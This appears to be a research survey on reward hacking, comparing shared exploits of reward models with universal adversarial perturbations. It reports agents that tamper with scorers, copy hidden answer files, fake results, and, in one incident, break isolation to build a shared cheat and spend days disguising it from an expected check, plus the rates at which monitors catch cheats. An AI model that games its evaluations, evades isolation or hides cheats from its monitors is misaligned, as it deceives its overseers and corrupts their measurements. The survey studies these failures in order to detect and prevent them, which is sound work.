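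The study is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning can find severe errors in a highly ranked reward model, but weak evidence that an ordinary training run would find them. The master keys are better evidence of what an ordinary run can find, since one found several of them without help. Repeating the gibberish experiment with no mapping, once with the penalty and once without, would show how much each restraint matters.

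### Collapse without exploitation

A policy can collapse into very uniform responses without exploiting a flaw in the reward model, which would mean getting a higher measured reward than its responses deserve. Collapse and exploitation occurred together in Zhao and colleagues' run.

In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a collapse with a reward that looks correct. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. A rewritten program earned 0 if it failed any test and otherwise earned its speedup, so a program that ran twice as fast earned 2. They measured running time in a simulator so that timing noise couldn't produce false speedups.

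Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The researchers trained it with group relative policy optimization and with RLOO, which also compares responses within a group. Both policies learned to return the original program. More than 98% of their responses passed the tests, and the average reward settled just below 1. Taking the best of 1,024 responses to each test problem gave an average speedup of 0.98 for one algorithm and 0.96 for the other.

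Returning the input is a shared strategy because it works on every prompt, though it isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, since 1 is the right reward for an unchanged program. The overlap test would miss it because the responses differ as much as the original programs do, and the transplant test would miss it because a copied program fails the tests of any other problem. A search for the best fixed text would find nothing either, so it can miss even a very simple rule that a policy learns for using its prompt.

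The difference in expected reward explains the collapse. At the start, about 2.7% of attempts at a rewrite succeeded, counting incorrect programs as failed attempts. Successful rewrites would have needed an average speedup of about 36 for attempts to match, on average, the certain reward of 1 for copying.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues propose a different objective that gives more weight to rare successes. For each level of reward, it divides one unit of credit among the responses in the group that exceed that level, so a response gets all the credit for levels that only it exceeds. In an invented example, a group of 16 contains 12 copies, three failed rewrites and one rewrite that is three times as fast. The table shows how far each response is above or below its group's average under each method, before any rescaling.

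| Response | Ordinary reward, relative to the group | Tail-weighted credit, relative to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 12 copies | +0.06 | −0.11 |
| Each of the 3 failed rewrites | −0.94 | −0.19 |
| The successful rewrite | +2.06 | +1.89 |
| All four rewrites together | −0.75 | +1.33 |

Training with ordinary rewards discourages rewriting because the failures outweigh the success, whereas training with tail-weighted credit encourages it. In the real experiment, the tail-weighted method reached an average reward of 2.92 in training and an average speedup of 7.7 for the best of 1,024 responses.

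The same arithmetic should apply to exploits. An exploit that has to fit each prompt closely will often misfire while the policy is still learning it, so ordinary training will discourage it, as it discouraged rewriting. A stock phrase that works on nine prompts out of ten rarely misfires. This is a reason to expect exploits that work across many prompts, independent of the limits of a single set of weights. It also suggests that a method designed to preserve rare, high-scoring responses would preserve rare exploits if the reward were flawed, though Ramasubramanian and colleagues didn't test that.

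### When the reward is a majority vote

In some training methods, the policy supplies its own reward. It answers a question several times, and the most common answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The hope is that the most common answer is usually right. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that this reward leads a policy to give a single answer to a question, whether or not that answer is right. Their argument goes as follows:

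1. Let y* be the answer that the policy is most likely to give. It is treated as the most common answer among the samples, so it earns 1 and every other answer earns 0.
2. An update with step size η changes the log probability of y* by about η · π(y*) · ‖∇ log π(y*)‖², where π(y*) is its current probability. The other answers contribute nothing, because their reward is zero.
3. This quantity is positive, so the probability of y* rises, and y* remains the most likely answer.
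4. A probability can't exceed 1, so the process converges, and the limit is 1.

The upper bound alone doesn't prove the last step, since a rising quantity can level off below its bound. This one can't, because the change in step 2 shrinks to zero only when y* already has probability 1.

For example, suppose the policy gives a wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3 and another wrong answer with probability 0.2. One update of size 1 changes these probabilities to about 0.59, 0.24 and 0.17. The probability of the right answer falls from the first step and never recovers.

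For simplicity, the proof assumes that the KL penalty is too small to matter and that the policy is "tabular", meaning it has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every question. A tabular policy shares nothing between questions, so the theorem covers one question at a time, and the policy can settle on 12 for one question and 7 for the next.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues mention a more extreme outcome, a policy that answers "0" to every maths problem, but they don't prove that it happens. This policy would get full reward because its votes would be unanimous. So would any other policy that always gives the same answer to the same question. The universal value, the policy value and the per-input value are therefore all 1, and the reward doesn't favour giving one answer to every question over giving different answers to different questions. If a real policy did learn to answer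 "0" to every problem, the cause would be the shared weights, since one answer for every question is easier to learn than a separate answer for each.

This reward also breaks the transplant test's assumption that a response gets the same score whichever policy wrote it. That assumption holds for a reward model, but under a majority vote the score depends on the policy's other answers. "0" gets a reward of 1 from a policy that always says "0" and no reward from a policy that usually says "7". The policy creates the exploit by becoming consistent, so an attacker couldn't find it in advance by searching for a text.

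In practice, the collapse seems to take longer than a short training run. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared several methods, including TTRL, which rewards the majority answer. Training with TTRL raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 500 maths problems from 63.6% to 67.8%, slightly more than the 67.4% from training with the correct answers. The starting model's most common answer was presumably right often enough for the vote to help. But they also found that the majority-vote reward became less reliable as training went on. Their own method, which also looks at whether the intermediate reasoning steps lead towards the final answer, was more stable.

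Their measurements are a reason for caution about the overlap test, because training on an accurate reward narrowed the policy almost as much as training on a flawed one. Self-BLEU is a score that rises as a model's sampled solutions share more wording. On the maths problems, it was 0.688 before training, 0.927 after training on the majority vote, and 0.920 after training on the correct answers. To show that repeated phrases come from an exploit, researchers would need to compare the policy with one trained for just as long on a reward they trust, as well as with the starting model.

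## Are exploits shared across inputs easier to find and remove?

If a policy can use only exploits that recur, a developer might notice one in a sample of responses, mark it as bad and retrain the reward model. If the policy exploits its reward model on 5% of prompts, a developer who reads 60 random responses has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, whether the policy uses the same phrase each time or a different trick for every prompt. A shared exploit may be easier to remove, though, because one correction may remove the phrase from the responses to every prompt, while correcting a trick that fits one prompt may leave all the others in place.

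The developer also has to recognize that the response is bad, which is easy with gibberish but much harder with an answer that is slightly too long or too flattering. Image researchers don't have this problem because they know the right label for every photograph they alter, so their experiments test only whether exploits can be removed.

### Retraining on universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make VGG-F, the classifier their universal perturbations had fooled most often (93.7% of new images), more robust. They trained it for five more passes through its training images, adding one of ten universal perturbations to each image with a probability of one half. A new perturbation computed for the retrained network still fooled it on 76.2% of new images. When they repeated the procedure with ten perturbations made for the retrained network, the rate was 80.0%. Further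 rounds never brought the rate below 76.2%.

This is probably because the pool was too small and didn't change. The same researchers had found that reordering the search images gives a nearly unrelated perturbation each time, so ten perturbations cover few of the possible ones. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suspect that a network retrained this way overfits to the fixed set.

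*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) treats the problem as a game in which the attacker and the classifier take turns, each responding to all of its opponent's past moves. This should keep the classifier from losing its resistance to old perturbations as it learns to resist new ones.

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, kept a single perturbation v throughout training and adjusted it slightly after every update to the network's weights w:

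minimize over w: max over v within the size limit: average over images x of [ loss of the network on x + v ]

The search for universal perturbations also used a cap on the loss for each image. Without the cap, the search can reach a high total loss by making the network extremely wrong about a few images without affecting the rest. The whole procedure takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

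The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with a maximum pixel change of 8. Each figure is the share of images that a finished network still labelled correctly under new attacks made against it.

| What the network trained on | Ordinary images | Under a universal perturbation | Under a strong per-image attack | Difference between the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 9.2 points |
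| Weak per-image attacks (one step) | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 51.0 points |
| Strong per-image attacks (seven steps) | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% | 40.3 points |
| A universal perturbation, updated at every step | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% | 74.6 points |

In the bottom row, the perturbation now lowers the network's accuracy by less than two points, a clear success against universal attacks. Results on ImageNet were more mixed. With a maximum pixel change of 10, a universal perturbation left an ordinary AlexNet with 3.9% accuracy and a retrained one with 42.0%, but retraining also lowered accuracy on unperturbed photographs from 56.4% to 49.5%.

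### Attacks that share a perturbation in small groups

Mummadi and colleagues trained classifiers against perturbations that only a few images had to share. They split each batch of training images into groups of s and computed one perturbation for each group. If L(s) is the average loss that the best such attack causes, then

L(1) ≥ L(2) ≥ L(4) ≥ … ≥ universal loss

L(1) is the loss from a separate attack on each image. The order follows because two groups with separate perturbations could always share one. Training on larger groups is therefore closer to training against a true universal perturbation, and it takes no more computation than ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it took 189 seconds per pass through the data, while the 2016 method and the game method each took more than 3,000 and gave less robustness at the same accuracy.

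Robustness here means the size of the smallest universal perturbation that makes a classifier wrong on 75% of images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, training against perturbations that were each shared by 64 images raised this size from 14.9 to 22.7 (on the 0 to 255 pixel scale) without loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 with a drop in accuracy from 93% to 90%. Training against a separate attack on each image did nearly as well, though the size was about 5 lower at the same accuracy.

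The next experiment used a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. The attacker tried to make it output the labels of a different, fixed scene. The table shows the smallest perturbation found that did this for at least 95% of pixels, though a better search might find smaller ones.

| Training | Separate perturbation for each image | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2.8 | 19.9 |
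| Against separate attacks on each image | 11 | 62.5 |
| Against perturbations shared by five images | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Both kinds of adversarial training cost about the same accuracy on ordinary scenes, but each protected best against the attack it had used.

Mummadi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack can do to an image. A per-image attack can add patterns from the target scene and weaken what is already there, such as the edge of a windowsill. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know where the windowsills will be. Training on universal perturbations therefore teaches the network to resist added patterns but does little to protect it when existing ones are weakened. For a reward model, the closest equivalent to weakening might be text that hides the answer's mistakes, which requires an attacker that can read the answer. A stock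 phrase can only add something that the reward model scores highly.

### What retraining leaves behind

Before retraining, a universal perturbation was a good guide to how far an attacker could reduce the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy, since it left 9.2% and the per-image attack left 0%. After universal adversarial training, accuracy under the two attacks differed by 74.6 points, so a developer who tested that network only with universal perturbations would think it nearly safe. Two networks can also have similar accuracy under universal attack but differ under the per-image attack. When Shafahi and colleagues used another rule for updating the perturbation, the network kept 91.6% accuracy under universal attack but only 2.6% under the per-image attack, where the version in the table kept 17.2%.

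Patching a reward model against stock phrases could have the same effect. The retrained judge in Zhao and colleagues' study almost never accepted the "master keys", and the remaining risk comes from policies that fit an exploit to each question. A policy's results must lie between those of universal attacks and those of per-input attacks, and that range is very wide for a classifier hardened in this way. An experiment could narrow the range by attacking the hardened classifier with a network that computes a perturbation from each image, like those of Poursaeed and colleagues. If the network did hardly better than a fixed perturbation, removing shared exploits would remove most of what a policy can use.

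The weaknesses left after hardening may also be more general than the ones they replace. Shafahi and colleagues made per-image attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and tried each set on the other four. Attacks made on the network hardened against universal attacks were the most damaging. They reduced the other networks' average accuracy to 35.4%, compared with 56.8% to 74.9% for attacks made on the other networks. By analogy, an exploit that still works on a retrained reward model might also work on a second reward model that the developer keeps as a check.

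### Retraining a reward model

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* applies the same idea to text with a method called Adv-RM. A separate policy looks for responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both on a common scale, the attack policy's reward for a response is

R₁ − λR₂, if R₁ is above the target's average score for ordinary responses to the same prompt

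R₁ − C, otherwise

The constant C is large enough that the second case always gets a lower reward. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so that a low score from the second model counted for far more than a high one from the target. Otherwise the policy might find good responses that both models rate highly, but by different amounts.

Disagreement between the models was a useful sign of bad responses only when it was large. In a test that used a bigger reward model in place of human judgement, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation among the attack policy's responses (−0.70).

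The attack worked on three highly ranked reward models. Human judges compared each adversarial response with an ordinary response that the reward model had scored lower. They judged the adversarial response worse in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model and 79% for the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. Skywork's model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to responses without punctuation.

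These habits work on many prompts, which supports the idea that a trained attacker finds recurring exploits. But a list of fixed phrases would miss at least two of the three, because repeating the prompt produces different text for each prompt and leaving out punctuation adds no text to match.

To repair a reward model, the researchers kept only attacks that scored above ordinary responses and on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each attack with a better-than-average ordinary response to the same prompt, labelled the ordinary response as preferred, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data. Then they trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

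The repair also helped an ordinary policy, which is the more important test. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the repaired reward model, independent judge models rated its responses better than the starting model's for two to three times as many steps as with a conventionally trained reward model. So the exploits that a deliberate attacker found had something in common with those that ordinary training finds, or at least the repair generalized from one to the other. The policy's peak quality improved only slightly in the synthetic test. The repair raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.3% to 84.0%, whereas retraining image classifiers reduced their ordinary accuracy.

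About 1,000 pairs also worked best, and adding more made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted to the attacks because they weren't very diverse. If a policy's exploits do follow a few patterns, it makes sense that a modest number of examples would be enough to remove them.

Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, three times as much as ordinary RLHF, and it can't detect a flaw that both reward models share, such as a preference for long answers. The attack failed after two rounds, but it's unclear how much this shows, because the researchers retested with the kind of attack they had trained against, which is an easier test than Go programs have faced.

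### Go programs after a patch

After Wang, Gleave and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, their next attacker found the ring trap. According to FAR AI's essay, this attacker needed about twenty times as much training as before to start winning decisively, so the patch did make attacks harder to train.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against the ring attack. One trained the program on hand-made positions that contained the trap, another repeatedly trained it against new attackers, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of these protected against the attacks already known, but newly trained attackers beat all three defended programs. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

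This is evidence against the idea that a recurring exploit is easy to remove. By then the ring attack was public knowledge, Go players could recognize it and explain it in a few sentences, and the defenders could generate as many examples as they liked. The programs still didn't learn a general way of handling such groups. A phrase like "Thought process:" is probably much easier to remove, since a judge only has to learn that an answer without content is wrong. An exploit that is a plan, with details that change from case to case, may still work after many examples of it have been added to the training data.

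### How often do people need to correct the reward model?

Commenters on FAR AI's essay argued at length about whether any of this matters for RLHF. One sceptic pointed out that developers can keep collecting human feedback while the policy trains. If the policy starts to exploit the reward model, people mark down the bad responses, and the updated reward model stops rewarding them. On this view, a reward model only has to be accurate about the current policy's responses until the next round of feedback, rather than resist every possible attack. A weak reward model means developers need more human labels, and the sceptic expected that need to shrink as models improve. The sceptic also counted the KL penalty as part of the protection.

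One of the essay's authors accepted much of this for ordinary RLHF but worried about how many corrections it would take. In the author's worst case, the process never converges and the policy moves from one exploit to another, which would make it useless though probably not dangerous. The number of corrections might grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one, or only linearly if the reward model generalizes well from each correction.

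Suppose a reward model overrates 20 odd habits, and any combination of them makes an exploit. If each correction teaches the reward model to stop rewarding one habit wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough. If each correction covers only the exact combination that people saw, removing every exploit takes about a million corrections (2²⁰).

The 2016 image experiment looks like the author's worst case. Each round removed some perturbations, the next search found others, and the fooling rate settled near 80%. The universal training of Shafahi and colleagues looks more like the sceptic's picture, because the attack and the defence changed together and the network ended up resisting new universal attacks. The main difference is how often the defence was updated. Even a short delay weakened it. In a version of their method that needed less computation, each change to the perturbation used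 the network's weights from one step earlier, and AlexNet's accuracy under attack was 28.3% instead of 42.0%.

That gives the sceptic some support, but the images needed no new human labels. The CIFAR-10 run changed its perturbation 80,000 times and used 128 labelled images at each step, and the labels stayed correct because a photograph of a frog with a faint pattern on it is still a photograph of a frog. People can't compare responses nearly that often. The author made a similar objection, expecting that developers who want a policy to do much better than people would need far more training steps, and that the policy would exploit the reward model before enough new human data arrived.

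Adv-RM gives a rough idea of how much a few corrections help. With two rounds and at most a couple of thousand extra comparisons, the policy could train for two to three times as many steps before quality fell. This fits the sceptic's claim that each update allows a bit more optimization. It is weaker evidence about convergence, since the policy still got worse eventually. Adv-RM also needed no human labels for the exploits it found, which would make frequent updates cheaper.

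The argument is harder to settle for tasks that are too complex for people to judge. The sceptic thought similar reasoning holds for scalable oversight, where AI systems help people judge. The author replied that it fails there because people can no longer recognize and correct an exploit. The best case the author could see for the sceptic's view was that a model might only need to answer "I don't know" to strange inputs and leave the oversight procedure to settle them. The author thought this would still be hard, but plausibly easier than resisting every exploit. The sceptic agreed that people must be able to resist the policy's attempts to fool them, but considered this a separate problem.

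The sceptic and the author also disagreed about whether temporarily exploiting a reward model does lasting harm to a policy. The sceptic thought this brief training on bad rewards would have little effect on the policy's later behaviour. The author feared it might build up some part of the policy that works against its developers, and that later corrections could teach that part to avoid detection instead of removing it. None of the retraining experiments tests this, because they measure the defended network and not what happens to the attacker.

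The author suggested a way around the problem. Developers would train the policy for a while, collect human feedback on its responses and update the reward model. They would then restore the policy's last saved version and retrain it with the new reward model, so that the final policy keeps nothing it learned from a bad reward. Adv-RM does something similar by having a separate policy exploit the reward model. The author expected the rollback method to need many more human labels than ordinary RLHF, and proposed using the number of extra labels to measure the burden of a weak reward model.

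## Does a model that searches while it works still resemble a universal attack?

A developer who retrains a reward model is trying to remove exploits stored in the policy's weights. But many policies now work as agents, which run code, read the results and try again, sometimes for hours. An agent can discover a flaw in how one task is scored, use it, and carry nothing over to the next task. Its weights only need to contain the ability to look for flaws. In Millidge's terms, such an agent is an amortized optimizer that does some direct optimization while it works.

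### How much feedback is worth

In the earlier vector example, a network that could predict only one of two signs gained 4.1, while a separate search on each input gained 5.

Now suppose the network can try an attack, see the score and try again. It tries both values of the sign it can't predict, keeps the better one and gains 5. An attacker that can't predict either sign can also gain 5 by trying a fixed list of four attacks on each input. With feedback, even a fixed list can reach the per-input value, and the trained network's advantage is that it needs two tries instead of four.

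The number of tries an agent needs depends on how detailed the feedback is. Suppose there are 20 signs and the network can't predict any of them. If the score rises a little with each correct sign, the agent can change one sign at a time, keep the changes that help, and have all 20 right within 21 tries. If the agent learns only whether it passed, and passing requires every sign to be right, it needs about 500,000 tries on average. A model that gives a single answer has about a one in a million chance of passing.

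A model that reasons at length before giving a single answer falls in between. It can compare many candidates, but it has to judge them by its own prediction of their scores, which may be wrong.

No policy can beat the per-input value if the scorer stays the same, but agents with tools can sometimes change the scorer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts the exploits of tool-using agents into six categories, including tampering, where the agent changes the code or data that measures its success. An agent that does this can earn a reward that no response would have earned from the original scorer. A policy that only writes text for a reward model to score can't tamper with its scorer this way.

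### Exploits that appear partway through a task

In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models one attempt at each of 38 research tasks. An attempt could last up to 40 steps or an hour, and the agent could run a visible scorer as it worked. The instructions neither suggested nor allowed cheating, but the agents cheated 105 times, with every model cheating on at least three tasks.

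The researchers then looked for the first step at which an agent showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation. They found one in 51 of the 57 runs they examined, at a median of 71% of the way through the run. In 27 runs the tendency followed something the agent had seen, such as exposed answer labels, and in the other 24 it appeared in the agent's own reasoning. By contrast, the policy that collapsed into "Solution" used its exploit from the first word. The late start suggests that the agents found many of their exploits while working, or turned to them after honest work had failed. But part of the delay may be because an agent has little to submit, and so little to fake, until late in a run.

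How often the agents cheated depended far more on the kind of task than on the model. They cheated in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, where they could make claims that left little trace in code, and in 2.9% of attempts at tasks that required a specific working program. On one task, every model that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself, so the weakness was clearly in the task rather than in any one model.

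The tasks in Thaman's benchmark have several steps and can be solved honestly, but they also contain shortcuts. In one case, a model copied the answers from a file that the instructions never mentioned. In another, a model read the program that would check its work, saw that the program checked only the form of the results, and made the results up. Neither exploit would have worked on the other task. Simple changes to the environments, such as removing access to files that the models didn't need, eliminated 88% of the exploits without lowering the success rate. Developers can therefore remove many run-time exploits by fixing the environments, without retraining the model.

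### How far cheating can distort a measurement

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a model as cheating when the model improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

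| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Other benchmark results suggested that the model was not significantly ahead of competing models in software and research work, so the highest figure mostly reflects cheating. METR adds that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

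In METR's examples, the model finds hidden information about how a particular task would be graded, which is what a per-input attacker would look for. METR did not publish how many different cheats the model used, so the evaluation shows that run-time cheating is common but not how much it varies.

### Do the cheats differ from task to task?

The best data on this question come from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1,860 tasks from public benchmarks in which an agent works at the command line, and told models to look for ways to pass without solving the tasks as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second round of testing, they confirmed that 331 tasks could be cheated, and three models produced 3,632 successful cheats on them. They report that the exploits are specific to each task and don't rely on the software that runs the tests,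 which makes them harder to fix.

But the cheats fall into a few families. In 2,243 of them, or 62%, the agent submitted something that passed the tests but had no real logic in it, and in 1,071 it made up the expected output without computing it. A cheat can belong to several families. Each task has different tests for an empty program to pass, so the agent has to write new text to carry out the same plan, much like the ring trap in Go. The researchers didn't try one task's cheat on another, which would have measured the difference directly. The models were also told to cheat, so these proportions may not hold for agents that cheat unprompted.

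Agents that search at run time can also end up sharing an exploit, as OpenAI agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing the answers.

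The agents that began looking for a way to cheat usually had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Because all the tasks had the same scorer, agents with many different tasks worked together on cheats that would help all of them, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. By searching together, the agents gained this advantage over separate searches without any change to their weights.

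The agents then spent days trying to disguise the cheat, because they believed the scorer would check how they reached their results. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the cheat would have worked without the disguise. The agents had no feedback from the real scorer about the check and were searching against their own mistaken idea of the scorer.

These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

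### Has the shared exploit moved up a level?

A defender of the comparison with universal attacks could reply that the weights still store something the agent can use on every task. It is now a more general habit of working out how the score is calculated and looking for a gap, rather than a phrase that works on every prompt.

The habit of searching for cheats differs from a universal attack in how often it succeeds. The word "Solution" fooled one judge on 69% to 91% of questions. In *Terminal Wrench*, a deliberate search found a confirmed cheat on only 18% of tasks. Stronger agents might find more, but a model that searches on every task may still find cheats on only a minority of them.

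Training can nonetheless favour the habit of looking for a cheat first, because an agent with feedback can check whether a cheat works before relying on it. Suppose, with partly invented numbers, that an agent solves 40% of tasks honestly and that 18% of tasks can be cheated. A fixed exploit that works only on those 18% earns an average reward of 0.18, less than the 0.40 from honest work, so training discourages it. An agent that looks for a cheat and works honestly when it finds none also earns 0.18 from the tasks it can cheat. If the time spent looking lowers its honest success rate on the rest to 38%, those tasks add 0.31, and the total of 0.49 beats honest work even though each cheat fits only one task. When a policy gives single answers, training tends to remove exploits that often fail, but this pressure is much weaker when the agent gets feedback at run time.

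Researchers can also test the reply. If training teaches a general habit, a model that learns to cheat on some tasks should cheat more on tasks that need different cheats.

Two older studies support this. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), assistants trained on increasingly exploitable settings became more likely to exploit later ones after succeeding at the easier ones. Some tampered with their reward without being trained to. The description matches experiments by Denison and colleagues (2024). In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless examples of reward hacking. Thaman reports that the cheating spread to new settings and sometimes led to unrelated harmful behaviour.

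Newer experiments measured how far cheating spreads. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that could be cheated. They tested it on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. They also used tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, where the prompt reveals a flawed grading rule, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested whether cheating on code makes a model more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user), and whether sycophancy makes it cheat more on code.

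| Learned to exploit | Tested on | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | New short programming problems with impossible tests | 3% | 38% |
| Coding tasks | Software repair with impossible tests | not given here | slightly higher |
| Coding tasks | Writing tasks with flawed grading rules | not given here | slightly higher |
| Code tests | Sycophancy | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Sycophancy | Code tests | 4.2% | 28.3% |

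The first three rows come from Khursheed and colleagues and the last two from the auditing paper. The last two are the strongest evidence for the reply, because flattering a user and passing a faulty test have no text in common, so a stored phrase can't explain both. The first three rows are less favourable, since the cheating spread strongly only to tasks close to those used in training, which looks like a habit tied to a kind of work. But Khursheed and colleagues studied one fairly small model, which already cheated often on the writing tasks.

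Distance from the training tasks also mattered in a broader comparison. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings that included coding, customer service, sales and handling email. Cheating rose by between 32% and 170% after the training. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, and the training had included many coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

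*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that models that learned to cheat in its test environment also cheated on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and, less often, on harder problems from LeetCode. The paper attributes the lower rate on LeetCode to cheats being harder to carry out on harder problems.

### What happens when developers close the old loopholes?

When an exploit stops working, a model that has only stored that exploit should stop cheating, while a model with a general habit of cheating should look for another. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested this on a 14-billion-parameter coding model. The tests that supplied its reward had the same three families of loophole on every problem. After about 180 training steps, the model was cheating 40% of the time. The researchers then copied the model and trained each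 copy under a different reward.

When the researchers closed two of the three families, the model moved to the one that remained. Within 60 steps it was cheating on 49% to 61% of problems, depending on which family was open, and that family accounted for at least 85% of the cheats. The model's answers to direct questions showed that it recognized the remaining loophole 12 to 17 steps before it began to use it heavily.

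Beigi and colleagues trained the model with an accurate reward for 80 steps, which cut its cheating rate from 40% to 3%. When they restored the flawed tests, the model returned to frequent cheating in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Its ability to describe the gap between passing the tests and solving the problem had barely changed during the accurate-reward training.

These results fit the reply, but they also fit a simpler explanation. The model may already have used all three families occasionally, so closing two may only have led training to reinforce the third. The old cheats may also have remained in the weights, which would explain the quick return. To distinguish a habit from stored cheats, researchers would have to open a loophole of a kind the model had never seen and check whether it cheats there sooner than an untrained model. The adaptation also took place over many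 training steps, so it is not evidence of search within a single task.

### What still holds for a single answer

A chat policy that answers once, without tools, still depends on the exploits in its weights. Stock openers learned in training, and coding shortcuts that recur when every problem has the same faulty tests, are still good examples of shared exploits.

A model that gives only one answer can still exploit something specific in its prompt. If the prompt contains a flawed grading rule, the model can fit its answer to that rule without trial and error. In the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the prompts in two multiple-choice settings state which action or wrong answer will earn a high score. They designed their settings so that cheating wouldn't require great ability, which means the suite tests a model's willingness to cheat more than its ability to search.

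Extra reasoning may have made little difference there because the weakness was in plain view, so the models didn't need to search for it. All the models that could vary their effort cheated more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. More reasoning could matter much more on tasks where the agent has to find the flaw itself, but we can't tell from this experiment.

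A check for recurring phrases is likely to miss most cheats by an agent with tools, so a monitor has to judge what the agent did on each task. Bercovich and colleagues tested a language model as the monitor, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the cheats when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the agent's actions and their results.
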